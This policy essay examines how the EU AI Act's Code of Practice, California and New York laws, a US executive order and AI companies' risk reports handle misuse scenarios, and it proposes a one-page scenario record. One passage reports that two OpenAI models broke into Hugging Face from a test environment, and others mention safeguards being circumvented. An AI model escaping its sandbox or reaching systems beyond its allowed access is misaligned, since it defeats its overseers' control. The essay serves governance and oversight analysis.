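The Code's one sentence on writing scenarios requires the developer to write "appropriate" ones, in an appropriate number and at an appropriate level of detail. It doesn't mention an actor, an access path or a baseline. The Code is more specific about model theft, and requires the developer to name the threat actors its security should stop, including insiders. A developer could therefore describe carefully who might steal its model but only vaguely who might misuse it.

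The Model Report, which the developer sends to the Commission's AI Office, fills some of these gaps. Among other things, it must contain:

- the versions of the model on the market or in use, and how their safeguards differ
- the developer's assumptions about how people will use the model
- an estimate of each risk, which can be a number or a word such as "moderate"
- the results of relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each
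- the limitations of each safeguard
- the reasons why the risk is acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold

The item on versions comes closest to an inventory of access paths. The contractor platforms offered Claude without its blocking classifiers, so a complete report would have listed them separately. But a developer can report only the differences it knows about, and Anthropic hadn't noticed this one. The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for safeguards being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". Most of the tests in the previous section concern circumvention, but on the contractor platforms a setting had deactivated the classifiers.

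The developer must send the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The office can accept the full report up to 15 business days late if the developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim version first. The developer must update the report when something seriously undermines the report's reasoning, and generally every six months for its most capable models. The public gets only a summary, and only where necessary.

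### How the EU enforces these duties

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and order changes (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also restrict a model's availability and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

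The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has limited capacity to check the answers. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Code's lead drafters had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. In July, two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

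### California, New York and the June order

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A risk is catastrophic under the law if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

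This definition sets a baseline: information from a model doesn't count towards the risk if people can get it in much the same form from a public source other than an AI model. A developer therefore can't discount its model's answer just because a rival's chatbot would have given the same one. Otherwise, every developer could excuse its own model by pointing to the others.

The definition is narrower for cyberattacks, covering a model that carries out an attack without meaningful human oversight. Claude did most of the work in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, but people chose the targets and approved each break-in, so a developer could argue that the law doesn't require a scenario for it.

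New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it close to the California law. The most noticeable difference is the deadline for developers to report a safety incident, which is 72 hours in New York and usually 15 days in California. Under the EU Code, the deadline depends on the harm, with two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

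Congress may still override some of the state rules. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft from around the start of June that would create a federal framework and temporarily pre-empt certain state AI laws.

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, doesn't require developers to write anything. It instructs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Agencies had until 1 August to design this framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity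 and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

The order's provisions on testing and early access cover only cyber, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify. They also state that they do not authorise mandatory licensing, but that statement applied only to the order's section on frontier models and didn't protect developers from other laws. Ten days after the order, the government used export-control powers to take Fable 5 offline. Discussing a written scenario before release might have done more to prevent that dispute than 30 days of testing, because the government and the developer disagreed mainly about the baseline.

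### What the companies publish

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model and, since February 2026, a risk report every three to six months that covers all its models together. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires each risk report to include the criteria for choosing threat models, the threat models themselves, the evidence about each AI model, the safeguards and how well they work, and the remaining risk. The company must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk and disclose any notable departures from the safeguards it described last time.

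OpenAI's April 2025 framework comes closer to requiring a record of each scenario. When a model reaches the "High" threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report that lists the safeguards against each route to severe harm and assesses the remaining risk. An internal advisory group reviews this report, while the public mainly sees the test results and a description of the safeguards in the system card. Google DeepMind has also published reports on individual models under its framework, and organises them by type of risk. Its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro focused on whether the model had reached the company's capability thresholds.

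A document about one model is available when people start using it, but it can easily miss problems that involve several models, such as a platform that offers them without classifiers. A company-wide report is better suited to finding those problems. Anthropic wrote in February that it had considered all its models, "including those we run only internally", but it overlooked the contractor platforms. A company-wide report may also appear months after a release. Anthropic partly makes up for this by promising a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model much more capable than any it has already assessed.

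The companies' documents are weakest at stating what their threat scenarios exclude. Anthropic's policy requires it to explain how it chose its threat models, but not to list the actors, access paths and harms it left out. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic published test results and a conclusion about uplift, but it didn't publish a detailed list of activities outside the cyber classifiers' scope until a month later. That list is more useful than another test score for finding gaps.

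For chemical and biological weapons, the July policy also kept the "product surfaces" wording that had made contractors easy to overlook. It mentions contractors and less restricted internal tools only under the threshold for AI that can automate or dramatically accelerate research. Anthropic had discovered the gap on its contractor platforms three months earlier.

### Outside checks

Governments can test a developer's claims directly. The UK AI Security Institute has been building its evaluation team since November 2023, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The institute found ways around Fable 5's cyber safeguards before launch. In the United States, CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) adds that outsiders can supply expertise a company lacks and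 use methods independent of the company's own.

These benefits depend on what the outsiders can see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU Code calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators but doesn't specify what that means. Its requirements for the period after release are clearer. Some independent evaluators must then get free access to the most capable version of the model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe. The developer generally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

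A reviewer can also check a developer's reasoning instead of its model. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate.

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, which isn't very low, the survey would still have shown unanimous agreement that the model was below the threshold.

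Five employees initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. One never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR expected Anthropic to correct that statement. METR still accepted the overall conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of people using Opus 4.6 with no credible report that it had automated a risky field of research.

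METR's review shows that an outsider can find faults that a company's own review missed. But METR began its work in March, after Opus 4.6 was released, and finished in late April. It didn't review the chapters on chemical and biological weapons, where the contractor platforms should have appeared. Even a reviewer of those chapters would have had to ask who else could use the models, because nothing in the text suggested that the platforms existed.

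GovAI's September 2026 proposal for embedded assessments would have outside assessors work inside the company. With access to the company's systems, they could compare a report with what is actually running. They would still need permission to examine systems the company had not chosen to show them.

### A one-page record for each scenario

The rules and company policies require most of the information needed to check a scenario, but they scatter it across long documents. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could combine the EU Code and SB 53 in one framework for managing risk in general. A record for a single scenario could be much shorter.

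The table below combines these sources and the earlier cases, but no regulator has adopted it as a form. The last column gives entries for one of Anthropic's contractor platforms as of February 2026. The test is hypothetical, its result follows from what Anthropic later disclosed, and the job titles are invented.

| Field | What to write | Entry for a contractor platform |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Skill, resources, time and intent | One person with a basic science background and several months, who takes a job with a vendor in order to misuse the model |
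| Access path | The route, its users, who vets them and which models they can reach | Human-feedback platform with about 50,000 people across all such platforms; outside vendors do the vetting; list every model the platform's keys can open |
| Tasks | The steps where the model could help | Planning, obtaining, producing and deploying a known biological weapon, with details in a restricted annex |
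| Harm | Its type and scale | Mass casualties (CB-1) |
| Baseline | What the actor could do without this access | Search engines, textbooks and videos; in a separate estimate, other available models with their safeguards |
| Safeguard | Everything meant to stop or detect the misuse | Trained refusals, blocking classifier, logging, vendor screening |
| Test | A check on the live system | Log in as an ordinary contractor, send a harmless prompt that the classifier should block, and look for it in the log |
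| Result | Date, outcome and residual risk | Failed: no block and no log entry; risk not acceptable until both work |
| Known exclusion | What this record doesn't cover | Experts who disguise their work; contractors who steal a key (separate record) |
| Responsible person | Who owns the risk, and who checks | Head of data collection owns it; head of safeguards checks the test |
| Event that forces revision | Changes that make the record unreliable | New vendor or model, any change to classifier or logging settings, a month without flags |

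The result field should allow three outcomes: passed, failed and not tested. A "not tested" entry would at least have shown the person approving the report that nobody had verified a safeguard for 50,000 people.

The responsible person needs enough authority to close the access path, which is why the example names the head of data collection. The Code separates this role from monitoring, so the executive who supports and monitors risk management must not also run the research or products that create the risk. It also assigns oversight, usually to a board committee, and independent assurance, usually to auditors. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a checklist for dividing these responsibilities because this part of the commitment most needed clarification. For one scenario, naming the owner and the checker is probably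 enough.

Each known exclusion should point to either another record that covers it or a named person's decision to accept the risk. Otherwise, a developer could exclude trained experts from the novice record, never write a record for experts, and leave that risk unaddressed even though the form lists the exclusion.

A company with six subjects and five access paths would need 30 such pages, one for each combination. That is manageable compared with the 186 pages of Anthropic's August risk report. The developer might need several records where different actors use the same path, but it could combine routes that have the same users and safeguards. Keeping the tests up to date would take more work, but a record based on last year's settings could be more misleading than no record.

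### Keeping secrets in a report that others can check

Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, in which the developer would show the detailed tasks only to vetted reviewers. The exact test prompts must also stay confidential, because they could help an attacker tune a jailbreak. A contract may require the developer to keep vendors' names confidential too. The date of the last test is usually safe to publish.

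A failed result is harder to handle because announcing it before the problem is fixed could help people exploit it. If Anthropic had announced in February that contractors could use Claude without the biology classifiers, some people might have applied for the job to get that access. The developer should tell the regulator and its reviewers immediately, fix the problem and then publish the result. A deadline would keep the developer from using an unfinished fix as an excuse never to publish.

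A published version should at least show readers where text was removed. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason for it. Under SB 53, developers must describe the nature of their redactions and the reasons for them, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the redacted text for five years. Readers learn very little if the only explanation is "public safety." A note such as "We removed two production steps, but no actors or access paths" would tell them more without helping an attacker.

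Someone independent then has to read the unredacted version. For its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) showed the redacted passages to METR and an internal team and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate. Under its current policy, external reviewers must also consider whether any missing text is important to their disagreements with the report. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted version and can report concerns anonymously.

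But Anthropic requires external review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A report on models below that threshold doesn't need external review, even if an important biological scenario is redacted. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee it, can request a review in other cases, but had not done so for the August report, according to thezvi. Tying the requirement to the redactions alone would make more sense, since readers need help with missing evidence whichever threshold the model has crossed.

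The reviewer must also be free to publish criticism. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the February report, although it made no redactions and let METR say publicly that a review was under way. This offered some protection, because people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants the company's control over future reviews limited to removing sensitive details, which would be a clear improvement.

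A developer can also let others check later that it hasn't rewritten a confidential record. On release day, it publishes a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the complete file. Changing even one word would produce a different string. A regulator or court that later obtains the record can recalculate the hash and compare the two. A match would confirm that the developer wrote down this scenario and these exclusions before release, but somebody would still have to check whether they were right.
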